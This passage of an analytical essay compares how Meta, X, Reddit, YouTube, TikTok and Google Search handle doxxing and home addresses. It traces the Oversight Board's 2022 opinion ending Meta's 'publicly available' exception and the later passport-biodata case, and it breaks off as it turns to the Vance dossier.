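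The 50,000 figure is a rough measure of how hard it would be to find someone. In a small town a stranger can ask in a shop, but knowing that someone lives in Chicago barely helps. Meta gives no reason for choosing that number, and any fixed cutoff treats some similar places differently, since a town of 49,000 people is no easier to search than one of 51,000. The measure also seems to use the whole city's population, so a neighborhood of 3,000 people in a city of two million would not count, although it is easier to search than many of the towns that do. Postal codes count everywhere, but a British postcode may cover part of one street while an American ZIP code can cover tens of thousands of people.

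A post with a photograph of a house breaks Meta's rule only if it meets all of several conditions. The photograph must show a single-family home, or the post must identify the apartment or building. The post must also identify the resident and give the location in one of the ways that count for a partial address. The resident must object, or someone must be organizing a protest against them. Finally, the house must not be the focus of a news story, but this condition does not apply if there is a protest. In an earlier version of the rule, naming a city of any size met the location condition.

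Meta is stricter about safe houses. Users may not post a safe house's address, pictures of it, the identities of its residents or the city it is in, however large, unless the safe house publicizes its own details. The ban on naming the city makes sense because a violent former partner who learns the city may already know which shelters to watch.

Meta also bans asking for another person's home address. A question like "Does anyone know where she lives?" contains no private information, but it invites someone to post some, and removing the question may prevent the answer. Not all the exceptions for sharing an address apply to asking for one. For example, a user may post an address to help find a missing person, but on a literal reading nobody may ask for one for the same purpose. The exception for phone numbers avoids this problem by covering both sharing and asking.

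A separate Meta policy, *Bullying and Harassment*, covers threats to expose someone. It bans threats to release a private phone number, home address, email address or medical records, including threats against public figures. This list is shorter than the privacy policy's, which bans publishing someone's passport number, while the harassment policy does not list threats to publish it. The harassment policy also excludes members of organizations that Meta has designated as dangerous. The privacy policy has no such exclusion, so Meta forbids publishing a member's address but has no specific ban on threatening to publish it.

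### X's shorter list and its four questions

X protects home addresses and other private locations, identity documents, non-public contact details, financial account information, health data such as medical records, and the identity of anonymous users. It has no population threshold and no separate rule for partial addresses. X says its reviewers consider the type of information, who is sharing it and why, and whether it is available elsewhere. It regards physical locations and phone numbers as riskier than other details. X will act against someone who posts information to harass, but may not act if the person was trying to help in a crisis.

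X's ban on threats is broader than Meta's because it covers all the private information on X's list. X also bans blackmail and offering or asking for a reward for exposing someone, so a user who offers $50 for a stranger's address breaks the policy. But X has no rule against simply asking, so requesting the address as a favor is allowed unless X treats the question as harassment.

X also lists what it does not consider private, which Meta doesn't do. The list includes names, ages, schools, employers, the locations of businesses, descriptions of someone's appearance, gossip, and screenshots of messages. This list makes decisions more predictable, because someone who wants to report a post for naming their employer can find out first that X will probably leave it up.

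### Reddit, YouTube and TikTok

In 2013 Reddit told users not to post personal information. Its *Content Policy*, as of 2024, instead prohibits "instigating harassment" and lists revealing someone's personal or confidential information as an example. A literal reader could conclude that posting an address is acceptable if it doesn't provoke harassment. Reddit guards against that reading by asking users to follow the spirit of the rules as well as the letter.

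YouTube's *Harassment & cyberbullying policies* ban content that shares non-public PII, threatens to share it or encourages others to share it. YouTube uses "PII" more broadly than Meta does, to include home addresses, email addresses and phone numbers. The ban applies even when people share their own details or share details by accident, so a streamer who mistakenly shows a private letter on camera breaks it. Anyone who uses fake details, for example in a training video, must label them clearly. The rules also cover spoken directions to another site, which is sensible because people on YouTube mostly talk.

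TikTok's rule depends on likely harm. It prohibits sharing personal information that enables stalking, identity theft or fraud, but does not define "personal information", according to ConductAtlas' *TikTok Community Guidelines*, an analysis by a service that tracks companies' terms. New guidelines took effect on September 24, 2026, but the privacy standard is probably the same, because the changes ConductAtlas detected concerned regulated goods. DeleteMe's *How to report doxxing on TikTok* lists specific types of information, including phone numbers, home addresses, passwords and identity documents, and mentions a ban on threats to dox. DeleteMe sells data-removal services, and its list may describe an older version of the guidelines.

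TikTok users can report any post, but TikTok said in its *California AB 587 Social Media Companies Terms of Service Report* (2026) that it finds the vast majority of the content it removes before anyone reports it. That share covers violations of every kind and may be lower for doxxing, since an address is harder for software to judge than nudity.

| Platform | Protected categories | Partial addresses | Anonymous identities | Threats to expose | Requests for information | Who may report |
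|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Official numbers and documents, contact details, homes, medical and financial records, hacked material | Bans them only in posts organizing protest or surveillance | No clause in the privacy policy | Bans threats to release a phone number, home or email address, or medical records | Bans requests for home addresses, contact details and official numbers, with some exceptions | Anyone for most posts; for some photos, only the person shown or a parent |
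| X | Homes and private locations, identity documents, contact details, financial accounts, health data, anonymous identities | No separate clause | Protects names and images of anonymous users | Bans threats to expose any private information | Bans offering or seeking a reward | Anyone if the abuse is clear; otherwise X may need to hear from the person exposed |
| Reddit (2024) | "Personal or confidential information", with no list | No clause | Allows pseudonyms; no separate clause on unmasking | Mentions only threats to post intimate media | No clause | No restriction in the policy |
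| YouTube | Home and email addresses, phone numbers, logins, passport numbers, medical and bank details, a minor's school | No clause | No clause | Bans threats to share PII | Bans encouraging others to share PII | Anyone |
| TikTok | Personal information that enables stalking, identity theft or fraud | Left to TikTok's judgment | Left to TikTok's judgment | Bans them, according to DeleteMe | Unclear | Any user |

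### Six posts about one person

Suppose a pharmacist named Ruth Halloran runs an anonymous account, Ledger Mouse, that criticizes local landlords. An angry landlord writes six posts about her. She has not agreed to any of them, and the details in them have not appeared anywhere else.

First the landlord posts Halloran's full address. Meta and X both forbid this. Meta's ban applies whatever the landlord intended and whoever reports the post, while X may wait for a report from Halloran or her representative unless the post is clearly abusive.

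Next he writes only that she lives on Alder Street. Meta would probably leave this up, since he isn't organizing a protest or surveillance. Meta's rules on residences do begin with a general ban on information that makes a home "reasonably identifiable", and naming a street with three houses might violate it. But if that phrase decided the matter, the detailed conditions for partial addresses would have no purpose. X bans sharing street addresses and "other identifying information" about private locations. It's unclear whether that includes a street name without a number, so the landlord's evident anger might decide the matter.

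In the third post he names the street again and invites people to stand outside her house on Saturday until she apologizes. Meta removes it, even if he asks everyone to be peaceful. X's privacy policy has no clause on protests, but inviting people to crowd a private person's home looks like harassment. X would probably remove the post too, though only after someone had judged the landlord's purpose.

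The fourth post repeats the call to protest but replaces the street with the name of a town. Meta removes the post if Halloran lives in a town of 8,000 people, but its privacy policy allows the post if she lives in a city of two million. X would have to rely on its rules against harassment to remove the post in either case, because neither place is a private location.

Suppose someone then replies to the big-city version, asking which street she lives on. The reply breaks Meta's rule even if nobody answers. On X, the question is allowed unless it comes with an offer of money or amounts to harassment, but an answer giving her full address would break the rules.

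In the fifth post, the landlord names the pharmacy where she works. X explicitly allows this, and Meta's privacy policy has no clause on employers. If he urges people to harass her there, Meta can remove the post under its harassment policy. But both platforms leave up a post that only names the pharmacy, even though a stranger could use it to find her during working hours, as Amy Boyer's killer did after buying her work address.

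X forbids the last post, which states that Ledger Mouse is Ruth Halloran. Meta's privacy policy does not mention pseudonyms, so the post would stay up unless it broke another of Meta's rules. An earlier version of the policy protected undercover officers and defectors from exposure. Meta has since removed those lines, though it may deal with such cases elsewhere.

### When a name is private on X

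X's clause on names is compatible with its clause on anonymous users if the latter protects only the link between an account and a person. Under that reading, the landlord may write that Ruth Halloran is a pharmacist and that Ledger Mouse is wrong about rents, but not that Halloran is Ledger Mouse.

The clauses conflict when a permitted detail reveals who runs an account. Suppose Halloran is the only pharmacist in a village, and the landlord writes that Ledger Mouse works at the pharmacy there. He has disclosed only an employer, which X does not consider private, but everybody in the village now knows that Halloran runs the account. X describes the protected identity as something "such as" a name or an image, so an employer could count too, but X does not explain which clause takes priority.

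The landlord could also reply to one of Ledger Mouse's posts with "Nice try, Ruth." The reply contains only a first name and would look harmless to a reviewer who didn't see the post above it, but its placement connects the name to Ledger Mouse.

It would make sense for the anonymity clause to take precedence in both cases, since otherwise it would prohibit only the clumsiest attempts to unmask someone. Until X confirms this, the result depends on how much of the conversation a reviewer reads and how generously they interpret two words.

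### Judging the information or the motive

Meta bans full addresses as a category, so a reviewer only has to recognize the kind of information in the post. X relies more on the poster's intent. A category rule is easier to apply consistently, and it covers people who mean well, such as the Reddit users who tried to identify the Boston Marathon bombers.

The Oversight Board favored more protection for addresses partly because reviewers have so much trouble judging harm. The Verge Today's *Facebook doxxing oversight board home address sharing policy* quotes the board as finding it "challenging to develop objective and universal indicators" that would separate dangerous posts from safe ones. This is a good argument for protecting addresses, because a mistake can get someone killed and people can have most conversations without sharing a house number.

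A category rule removes harmless posts, such as the birthday invitation, and misses harmful ones that don't contain a listed detail. Someone who posts a woman's workplace, her gym and the time she walks her dog has told a stalker more than a street name would, but may not have broken Meta's privacy policy. Users can also learn where the limits are and stay just inside them, for example by naming a city of 60,000 people instead of a street.

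A rule based on intent can deal with these cases, because the reviewer can consider what the poster is trying to do with the gym and the dog. It can also spare someone who shares a phone number after an earthquake. But a malicious poster can leave out the threat. Such a rule also gives the company more room to favor people it likes, as people suspected X of doing when it suspended users for naming StoneToss.

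Judging intent also puts more work on the victim. On X, anyone can report private information that someone has shared in a clearly abusive way, but in other cases X may need to hear from the person it belongs to. If the landlord posts Halloran's address in a friendly tone, her neighbor's report may not be enough. X may not act until she learns of the post and reports it herself, and in the meantime anyone who dislikes her can read it.

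Meta's clause on partial addresses avoids some of this difficulty. The reviewer only has to decide whether the landlord is organizing a protest or surveillance, not whether he hates Halloran, and he can hardly organize either without saying so in writing. The same approach could work for posts that name someone's employer. An outright ban would stop people from discussing who works where, but a platform could remove the name of a workplace when the post urges people to go there.

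## Does information stop being private once it has been published elsewhere?

The landlord in the last example posted details nobody had published before. Suppose instead that Ruth Halloran's home address appears in the public record of her pharmacist's license. The rule Meta applied in 2021 would have let him post it on Facebook, but Meta's current policy forbids that. X may or may not remove the post, and Google would leave the licensing authority's page in its search results if a government body owns the page.

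### The rule Meta had in 2021

Meta's published policy was vague about information that had already appeared elsewhere. Meta wrote that private information can become public through news coverage, court filings, press releases or other sources, and that it may then allow people to post the information. The details were in internal guidance for reviewers, which the Oversight Board described in its opinion.

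Under that guidance, an address was no longer private once "at least five news outlets" had published it. It also stopped being private if it appeared in any of these sources:

- court records, unless a court had sealed them
- professional and business licenses
- sex offender registries
- press releases from governments or the police
- financial statements that an organization had published about itself

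Property deeds and police reports did not count, and neither did real estate advertisements, although anyone may be able to get hold of them.

This list had little to do with how easily a stranger could find an address. A real estate advertisement is usually easier to find than a court file, but only the court file counted as making an address public. Someone sued over a garden fence could therefore lose protection that their neighbors kept. The five-outlet rule had a worse flaw, because five outlets are most likely to print a person's address during a scandal centered on that person. People lost protection just when the number of strangers angry at them was highest.

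In June 2021, Meta asked the Oversight Board for a policy advisory opinion (PAO). The request was not about a particular post. Meta's *Oversight Board Selects a PAO on Sharing Residential Information* lists five questions. Meta wanted to know which sources should count as making private information public, whether to exclude sources that are untrustworthy or hard to reach, and how to decide which ones to exclude. Its examples of doubtful sources were data aggregator websites, the dark web, and paper records that can be consulted only in person.

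The fourth question was about someone who posts the same information on Facebook and elsewhere at the same time. Without an answer, a doxxer could post an address on a blog and on Facebook in the same minute, then claim it was already public. Finally, Meta asked whether it should sometimes remove plainly public information because having it on Facebook made people less safe, even if that meant removing news articles.

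### Why the Board wanted to end the exception

The Board answered in February 2022. Reuters' *Facebook should tighten doxxing rules on home addresses, says its oversight board* (2022) described the answer as the Board's first policy advisory opinion. The Board had received 43 public comments, 29 of them from the United States and Canada, and had held two workshops.

The Oversight Board's first recommendation was to end the exception for private homes. Meta would no longer let people post a home address on the grounds that it was "publicly available", and the same would apply to photographs of homes that otherwise broke the rules. This made most of Meta's questions irrelevant for homes, since there is no need to rank sources if none of them can justify posting an address.

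One of the Board's three main reasons was that a public record loses its practical obscurity when someone copies it into a post that a large audience can see. Meta also told the Board that a "persistent concern" was whether the exception protected posts that could lead to harm offline.

The Board also thought the five-outlet rule was easy to abuse. "Media outlets" is a broad term that includes organizations with no ethical standards, and a malicious person could fake news articles containing the address.

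Finally, reviewers who applied the exception did not assess how dangerous a post was. They only had to establish where the information had appeared.

These reasons are not equally strong. Meta could have dealt with fake news sites by keeping a list of recognized outlets, or by dropping the outlet test and keeping the rest. Reviewers also still don't weigh harm now that the exception has ended. They remove published addresses instead of allowing them, so more harmless posts come down and fewer dangerous ones stay up, which is a good trade if the harm is as hard to undo as the Board believed.

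The remaining argument, about effort and audience, is the best of the three. It would apply almost as well to phone numbers, but the Board limited its recommendation to homes.

The Board's opinion also cites *Alkaya v. Turkey* (2012), a case in which a newspaper had published a famous person's address. The European Court of Human Rights found that the state had violated the right to privacy by failing to protect that person. Under European human rights law, then, a home address does not lose its privacy protection because the resident is famous or because the address has already been published.

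### The cost to news reporting

The Board itself raised the main objection to its proposal, which is that without the exception, Meta might take down more news articles, including some on matters of public interest. Facebook and Instagram distribute so much news that editors might leave out details, or change what they cover, to avoid having their articles removed or accounts suspended. Addresses can be important in stories about corruption, tax evasion or money laundering, especially if the suspect bought the house with the proceeds.

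The Board replied that such stories were exceptional and that Meta could protect them with its newsworthiness allowance, which lets it leave up a rule-breaking post when the public benefits from seeing it. A policy team makes that decision by weighing the public interest against the risk of harm, based on the content regardless of who posted it. The Board also said that public availability was a poor guide to newsworthiness. This seems right, because gossip sites might print a singer's address for no good reason, and an address that exposes a corrupt minister may never have been published before.

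The trouble is that the Board's reply works only if Meta actually uses the allowance, "frequently and consistently", in the Board's words. Meta said it had applied it to posts that broke the privacy policy about five times in the previous year. An editor deciding whether to print an address could hardly count on being the sixth. (The Board separately asked Meta to allow photographs of a house that is itself the subject of a news story.)

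Another drawback of removing the exception is that it stops people from passing on information a government has deliberately given them. Some governments publish the addresses of convicted sex offenders so that people nearby can know about them. Under the old exception, a neighbor could repost a registry entry. The Board named registries among the sources that should no longer count, and on a literal reading of the current policy, a neighbor who reposts an entry with a full home address breaks the rule. The ban is defensible, because vigilantes as well as worried parents use registries.

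### The milder options

The human rights standards that the Board applies require a restriction on speech to be the least intrusive one that works. The Board therefore considered several weaker measures:

- dropping the five-outlet rule but keeping the exception for official records
- putting a warning screen over addresses that were already public
- making posts that contained them less visible, for example by ranking them lower in people's feeds

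It concluded that these would interfere less with what people post but would not prevent enough harm, and that they might have unintended consequences.

That explanation is brief, but the Board may have had these problems in mind. Dropping only the five-outlet rule would have left Halloran exposed, because her address came from a license. A warning screen might deter someone scrolling past, but anyone who wants the address will click through. Lower ranking reduces the number of people who see a post, which helps when the danger comes from a large crowd. It helps much less if the landlord posts the address in a small group of people who already hate her, since it takes only one of them to harm her.

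### What Meta changed

In April 2022 Meta accepted the first recommendation in full, as Engadget's *Meta will close a loophole in its doxxing policy* reported. Meta acknowledged that people might no longer find an address on Facebook or Instagram that was still public elsewhere, but said the change would strengthen privacy. It expected to complete the change by the end of the year.

In a February 2023 update on the Oversight Board's recommendations, Meta (2023) said it was still working on removing residential information from the "publicly available carveout" in its guidance. It also said it would add the carveout to its published rules, so the exception would remain for other kinds of information. Three months later, Meta (2023) was still "planning to update" the guidance and hoped to finish by the next quarterly report.

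The privacy policy's change log shows that Meta used to list home addresses with phone numbers and email addresses, as contact information. Meta later moved home addresses into a section on homes, with the detailed conditions described earlier. None of the exceptions in that section covers an address that has already appeared elsewhere.

Any deletion of the five-outlet rule would not appear in the log, because that rule was only ever in Meta's internal guidance. But the same revision introduced other changes the Board had asked for, including the exceptions for official residences and houses in the news. Together, these changes and Meta's account of its plans in 2023 are good evidence that Meta has removed the exception for homes.

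Meta's ban on sharing full addresses had mentioned map pins on other websites, and a more recent revision broadened this to any information behind an "off-platform link". Linking to a people-search listing that shows a full address therefore breaks the rule, even though the address never appears on Facebook. Otherwise, a user could post the link and say that they only pointed to something public.

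Meta also kept its old warning, in the introduction to the policy, that private information may become public through news coverage, court filings or other sources, and that "we may allow the information to be posted". Meta has rewritten the surrounding text, but the warning's meaning has not changed.

Taken by itself, the sentence would restore the exception that Meta agreed to end. The more natural reading is that the specific rules on homes override it, and that it now applies to other information. But a user who reads only the introduction could reasonably think that an address from a court filing is allowed, and "may" lets Meta leave such a post up. Adding a few words to exclude home addresses would fix both problems.

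### When the owner made it public

Meta now has a different test for phone numbers and email addresses. People may share someone else's contact details if they were "made public by the individual". Meta added these words in the revision that gave homes their own section.

This test depends on who published the information, whereas the old one depended on how many outlets had printed it. The new test is much harder to cheat, because a stalker who sets up five fake news sites still cannot easily fake a post on the victim's own website. A number on a people-search site also stays protected, because a data broker published it. The drawback is that a reviewer may have to find out where a number first appeared, which could be hard if copies are all over the internet.

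The rule on contact details is less clear about people who publish their own number and later regret it. It ends with a condition in brackets that withdraws permission if it is "established" that someone is sharing the details without the owner's consent. This condition could apply to everything before it, or only to the exceptions for charities, missing people and businesses. A woman who once advertised her number could still have a hostile copy removed by objecting under the first reading, but not under the second.

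The Board recommended a similar test for home addresses, which would have let users reshare an address if the resident had posted it or agreed to its publication. Meta declined because it is often impossible to know whether a resident has consented. People at the Board's roundtables had also said that users often share their own details for one purpose in one place, such as a Facebook group, and then lose control of them. Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity explains this kind of case well, since someone who gives forty people in a gardening group an address for collecting seedlings is not giving it to everyone. The Board thought Meta could solve the problem by giving people a way to withdraw their consent.

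Meta's objection about consent seems to apply to phone numbers too. If reviewers can't tell whether a woman agreed to share her address, they will often struggle to tell whether she published her number. The better reason to treat the two differently is that exposing a home address can do more harm. Changing a phone number is a nuisance, but changing an address means moving house, and someone with a gun can use an address to find her at home.

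Meta's rule on official numbers and documents is stricter still, because it bars people from posting even their own. This can get in the way of protest, since someone campaigning against their own deportation, for example, might want to show their visa. The Board has since asked Meta to exempt adults who post their own identifying information as political speech, once it has the technical means to do so. According to Meta's *Oversight Board recommendations*, the company responded on August 7, 2026 that it would implement this in part, and the work was still in progress.

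### X keeps its options open

X also treats home addresses differently from contact details. If people post their phone number on their own public website, X may not consider it private. But it may act against someone who shares home addresses "even if they are publicly available", because of the potential for physical harm.

The word "may" leaves a lot undecided. Further down the same page, X permits users to share information that is publicly available elsewhere "in a non-abusive manner", and it doesn't exclude home addresses. If the landlord posts Halloran's address with a threat, he clearly breaks the rule. If he posts it politely, with a link to the license record, the page gives grounds both for removing the post and for leaving it up.

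X's permission also seems to apply no matter who published the information first. Its example is a number on the owner's website, but the general wording would cover a number on a people-search site too. If the landlord finds Halloran's number in a broker's profile and posts it without any abuse, Meta's rule on contact details forbids the post, but X probably allows it. This gap is serious because brokers publish so many phone numbers without asking the people they belong to.

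### How Google Search handles public pages

Google Search has to approach the question differently. Nearly everything in its results is on somebody else's website, so if Google refused to remove information that was already public elsewhere, it would remove almost nothing.

For years, Google's main test for removing personal information was harm. It would remove contact details only if someone had shared them with intent to do harm, according to Popular Science's *Google plans to give you more control over personal info*. Google's *New options for removing your personally identifiable information from Search* announced that people could now ask the company to remove search results showing a phone number, email address or physical address. 9to5Google (2022) reported the change on April 27, 2022, less than three weeks after Meta had accepted the Board's advice. A September 28 update to Google's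 *A new Search tool to help control your online presence* (2022) announced the launch of "Results about you", a tool for making these requests from the Google app.

The tool has since become partly automatic. Users enter their name and the details they are worried about, and Google regularly checks its results for matches and can send an alert when it finds one. Users can then ask Google to remove the result. The request must concern their own details on a page they don't control, since they could delete the information from a page they do control. The tool is for adults in certain markets. A separate form covers children and requests made for someone else.

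If Google approves a request, it usually hides the page from all searches. But if the page also contains something of public value, or information about other people or businesses, Google may hide it only from searches that include the person's name. This partly restores practical obscurity. Someone researching a property dispute can still find the page by searching for the dispute, but a stranger who searches for Halloran's name won't find it.

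Google has a separate test for doxxing, which a page can meet in either of two ways. It can contain personal information along with explicit or implied threats or calls for harassment, or it can contain "a significant amount of aggregated personal info without a legitimate purpose". The second way addresses the harm of compiling a dossier, which Meta and X do not list separately in their privacy policies. Google doesn't define "significant" or "legitimate", and a people-search company would presumably insist that its purpose is legitimate. That may not matter for an address or phone number, because Google doesn't consider purpose in its ordinary removal process.

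Google departs most from the Board in its exceptions. It won't remove contact details from results for pages owned by newspapers, government institutions or educational institutions, because it considers such pages valuable to the public. These sources overlap heavily with those that used to make an address public on Facebook. Meta's old exception would have covered an address in a government press release, or in a newspaper report if four other outlets had printed it too. Google's tool still can't be used to remove either kind of page from results.

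Google has a reasonable argument for being more cautious than Meta about removing published addresses. When Meta removes a post, the newspaper article that contained the address is as easy to find as before, whereas removing a Google result makes the whole article harder to find. But Google already has a less drastic remedy, because it could hide the article only from searches for the resident's name. That would still be a real loss if the resident were a politician, but much less of one if she were a witness whose address a local paper had printed in passing.

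Google also lists business websites among the results that may have no removal option. This probably refers to pages where a firm gives its own contact details, because people-search sites are businesses too, and the tool would be of little use if it didn't cover them.

The Board rejected lower ranking as a substitute for removal, but Google uses both. When a site receives many valid copyright complaints, Google can treat this as a sign of poor quality and demote the whole site. It has developed similar methods for sites with pages removed under its voluntary policies. Demotion makes more sense for a search engine than for a social feed, because it can lower the ranking of thousands of pages about people who have never heard of the removal tool.

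Wong (2026) reports in *Stay in control of your personal information online* that more than 10 million people had used Google's "Results about you" tool by February 2026. In the same announcement, Google extended the tool to passport, driver's license and Social Security numbers. The figure is for users, not for approved requests or hidden pages. A successful request changes only what Google shows. The page stays online until its owner takes it down, and people can still reach it through a link, a social media post or another search engine.

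## When does the public interest justify publishing private information?

Meta no longer lets people post a home address just because it is already public. Anyone with a good reason to post one now needs either one of the rule's few narrow exceptions, which ordinary reviewers can apply, or a newsworthiness allowance, which only specialists inside the company can grant.

### The newsworthiness allowance

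Meta introduced its newsworthiness allowance in October 2016 after worldwide criticism for removing "Napalm Girl", the Vietnam War photograph of a naked child fleeing a napalm attack. The allowance applies to all of Meta's content rules, and few of the decisions made under it concern privacy.

At Meta, an ordinary reviewer can only escalate a post to the specialist team that weighs public interest against harm. According to Meta's *Our approach to newsworthy content*, the team asks whether the post reveals an imminent threat to public health or safety, or gives voice to a view under debate in a political process. It also considers whether the post is about politics or governance, and whether the country is at war, is holding an election, or has a free press.

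Meta adds that it removes even newsworthy posts when leaving them up "presents a risk of harm". In practice, its team weighs that risk against the public interest, although taken literally the standard would rule out nearly any post containing someone's address. The team can also put a warning screen over a post or restrict it to adults, which makes sense for a gruesome video but does little to protect a person whose address is in the post.

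A decision can be "narrow", covering one post, or "scaled", covering something like a phrase wherever it appears. Meta's yearly counts, each running from June 1 to June 1, include every policy:

| Year ending June 1 | Allowances | For politicians | Scaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 68 | 13 | Not given |
| 2023 | 69 | 9 | 17 |
| 2024 | 32 | 14 | 6 |
| 2025 | 44 | 20 | 6 |

These totals understate the number of posts involved, because one scaled decision can keep many posts up. But the totals are still tiny for a company whose policy team said in 2021 that it handled thousands of escalations a year. Politicians' share rose from 13% in the year to June 2023 to about 45% two years later, although Meta says it doesn't presume that anyone's speech is newsworthy, including politicians'. Perhaps politicians' posts reach the specialists more often.

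The numbers for privacy are even smaller. Meta reported only about five allowances to the Oversight Board for the year to November 2021. The Board asked for a newer privacy figure in a 2026 case, and Meta answered, but the published decision gives only the total for all policies.

Specialists can assess only the posts that reviewers escalate to them. In 2022 the Board complained that reviewers had no criteria for spotting newsworthy posts and no clear way to escalate them. Meta had explained that reviewers escalated posts for other reasons, such as a crisis or a difficult decision, and the policy team then considered whether they were newsworthy. The Board wanted Meta to publish criteria for escalation that would cover investigations of corruption, tax evasion and money laundering.

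Meta declined. It said reviewers already learn in training that they can escalate posts that may be newsworthy, and that applying the balancing test at scale could introduce bias and inconsistency. That risk is a fair reason to keep the final decision with specialists, but the Board had asked for a list of subjects that reviewers should escalate, which would have left the decision with specialists. Using the list would also have required much less judgment from reviewers than applying the balancing test.

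Meta's page gives four examples, none of which involves the privacy policy. The closest is a video of men in uniform beating and mocking Armenian prisoners of war. Meta normally removes posts that identify prisoners of war, because exposure can endanger them. It left this one up, behind a warning screen, because it had no evidence that captors were using such videos to mistreat the prisoners further, and because the footage drew attention to possible war crimes. It also noted that similar videos were available elsewhere. The argument that one more copy does little harm can therefore still count in a specialist's risk assessment, even though Meta has agreed to stop accepting it as an excuse for posting a home address.

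### Official residences and houses in the news

If Meta had only ended its exception for published addresses, as the Board advised, pictures of the White House and 10 Downing Street would have become violations. The Board therefore also recommended letting people post addresses and images of official residences that governments provide to high-ranking officials, whether for a protest or a news report. Officials work in these buildings, usually have state security, and can expect less privacy there than other people can at home.

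Meta accepted this but found it hard to say who counts as high-ranking. New York or Los Angeles may offer its mayor a residence, while mayors in many other places live in their own homes. Meta said it would rely on its existing guidance about globally recognized positions, such as heads of state and ambassadors. It would allow protests where it could accurately identify the building, but officials' private homes remain off limits.

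The second exception covers photographs of a house that is the focus of a news story. The Board's examples were a politician accused of embezzlement who has acquired a lavish house, a candidate who lives outside the area they want to represent, and a campaigner for lower carbon emissions who owns homes with a large carbon footprint. In each case the house is evidence for the story. If a newspaper reports that a politician took a bribe and adds a picture of their house, the picture mostly helps people find the politician.

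This exception does not extend to addresses, because the Board thought them more likely to cause harm and less likely to serve the public interest. That distinction works well for the lavish house, since readers can see the marble columns without knowing the street number. It works less well for the candidate, because the story depends on where the house is. A reporter can name the town but would need the allowance to post the full address. The Board also specified that the ban on photographs of homes in posts organizing a protest does not apply to reporting on a past protest.

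### Protests outside private homes

The Board considered letting people organize protests at private homes, either generally or only when the target was an adult public figure. It rejected both ideas, mainly because a private home may have no security and because Meta's broad definition of a public figure can include journalists, election officials, abortion providers and dissidents. The Board thought Meta was "in no position" to separate worthy targets from unworthy ones. That seems right, because a rule that allowed protests outside an oil executive's house would also allow them outside the house of a doctor who performs abortions.

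Protesters also have a serious case under international law, which gives heightened protection to peaceful assemblies with a political message. That protection extends to organizing them online. Under UN guidance, protesters should generally be able to gather within "sight and sound" of the people they want to reach. They should be able to gather even on private property if there is no adequate public alternative and the protest won't significantly disrupt the owner's enjoyment of the property. A protest outside a house often takes place on a public street, where the protesters' claim is stronger.

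The Board answered that protesters could go to the target's workplace or to a public institution instead. This works when the target is a senator or a company director, but much less well when the target runs a business from home or has retired from public office. It also doesn't help if the workplace is behind a guarded gate.

The Board also distinguished a company from a state. Police who break up a gathering prevent it from happening, whereas people whom Meta stops from posting an address can organize with other tools. That is true, but it is in tension with the Board's argument that Facebook's reach makes an address more dangerous there than in a public record. If Facebook's reach matters that much, losing access to it also makes it harder for protesters to organize.

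The deciding factor is that a reviewer sees only a post, while a court deciding whether to restrict a protest can hear evidence about the street, the resident and the alternatives. The Board expected frequent mistakes if Meta asked reviewers to make the same assessment. American law has also accepted some limits on protests of this kind. In *Frisby v. Schultz* (1988), which arose from picketing outside an abortion doctor's home, the Supreme Court upheld a town's ban on residential picketing. But the Court read the ban narrowly, as applying only to pickets focused on a particular house, so protesters could still march through the neighborhood.

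### The torn passport

In August 2025 a leading German news agency posted a photograph on Facebook that showed the personal details in a torn Russian passport. Russia had imprisoned the owner, a dual German and Russian citizen, for treason after he photographed a military unit near his home, and had later released him in a prisoner swap. At a press event in Germany he tried to burn the passport, then tore it up and threw it on the ground, saying he was ashamed of Russia. The page with his personal details landed face up.

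The Oversight Board's *Showing Passport Biodata in News Reporting* describes how the photograph stayed up even though it broke Meta's ban on posting passport numbers. A few hours after publication, a classifier that looks for harmful posts likely to go viral flagged it, but Meta didn't prioritize the flag for human review. Two hours later a second classifier put the post in a queue, and several reviewers agreed that it broke the privacy policy.

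Because the account belonged to a news organization, the post then went through cross-check, a program that gives high-profile users additional review after an initial finding that they broke a rule. Internal specialists applied the newsworthiness allowance. An ordinary user who had taken the same photograph would not have received this additional review automatically. A reviewer would have had to notice that the post might be newsworthy.

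The specialists gave several reasons. The man had destroyed the passport in front of cameras, knowing that journalists would publish pictures. He appeared to be making a political statement about torture in Russia. The agency's caption explained the event without sensationalizing it, and the man had not reported the post.

Meta then referred its own decision to the Board. In *Passport Biodata Shown in News Reporting*, published on January 15, 2026, Meta asked whether it should be more flexible about people who reveal their own details in protest.

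A majority of the Board agreed that the photograph should stay up. It thought publicity was central to the protest and that Meta should respect the man's choice to accept the risks. The Russian authorities already knew everything on the page, and he was living in Germany. The majority gave limited weight to his failure to complain, accepting that silence alone does not prove consent.

The minority doubted that he had made any such choice. If the passport had burned as he intended, nobody could have read his details. He tore it up as a last resort, and the minority thought it "far-fetched" to treat this as consent to publishing his details. It also pointed out that the danger did not come only from the Russian state, since criminals could use the details for fraud and Russia has used private proxies to harass its critics abroad. News organizations could have reported the protest without showing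 the details.

The minority has the better argument about the passport number. Someone who tears up a passport in public wants the gesture to be seen, but readers could understand it just as well with the number covered. The majority's case is stronger if the only options are to keep the whole photograph or remove it, because removal would have suppressed a report of a political protest. Meta largely faced that choice once the agency had posted the picture. Meta mentioned that users can cover details with a sticker before posting, which would have avoided the dispute.

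### An exception for people who expose themselves

This case led the Board to ask Meta for an exception for adults who reveal their own details as political speech. The majority thought Meta granted the newsworthiness allowance too rarely for people to rely on it, and that it was the wrong test. Someone who burns their own passport has decided to take a risk, and the majority thought Meta should respect that decision whether or not it interested the public.

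The proposed exception would not have covered the case that prompted it, because it is for details "self-posted by an adult user" and the news agency posted this photograph. The majority acknowledged this and described the exception as a complement to the allowance. A newspaper reporting on a similar protest would therefore still depend on the specialists.

Meta had argued against such exceptions. It said that neither software nor reviewers can reliably tell why someone has posted a document, and that malicious users could publish somebody else's details and claim to be protesting. Limiting the exception to people's own documents answers part of this objection. But a reviewer would still have to establish that the account belongs to the person in the passport, and a stalker could open an account in the victim's name. The Board seems to have agreed that this is a real problem, because it asked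 Meta to develop the necessary technology before changing the rule.

Meta labelled this recommendation "Implementing in Part", which it does when it agrees with the overall aim and will do some related work. Its reply therefore doesn't commit it to adopting the exception as the Board wrote it.

### The Vance dossier

X had faced a similar question about redacting private details in September 2024, during the US presidential campaign. Ken Klippenstein, an independent journalist, published a 271-page dossier that Donald Trump's campaign had compiled while vetting JD Vance for vice president. The document appeared to come from an Iranian hack of the campaign, and several large news organizations had received material from it and chosen not to publish it.

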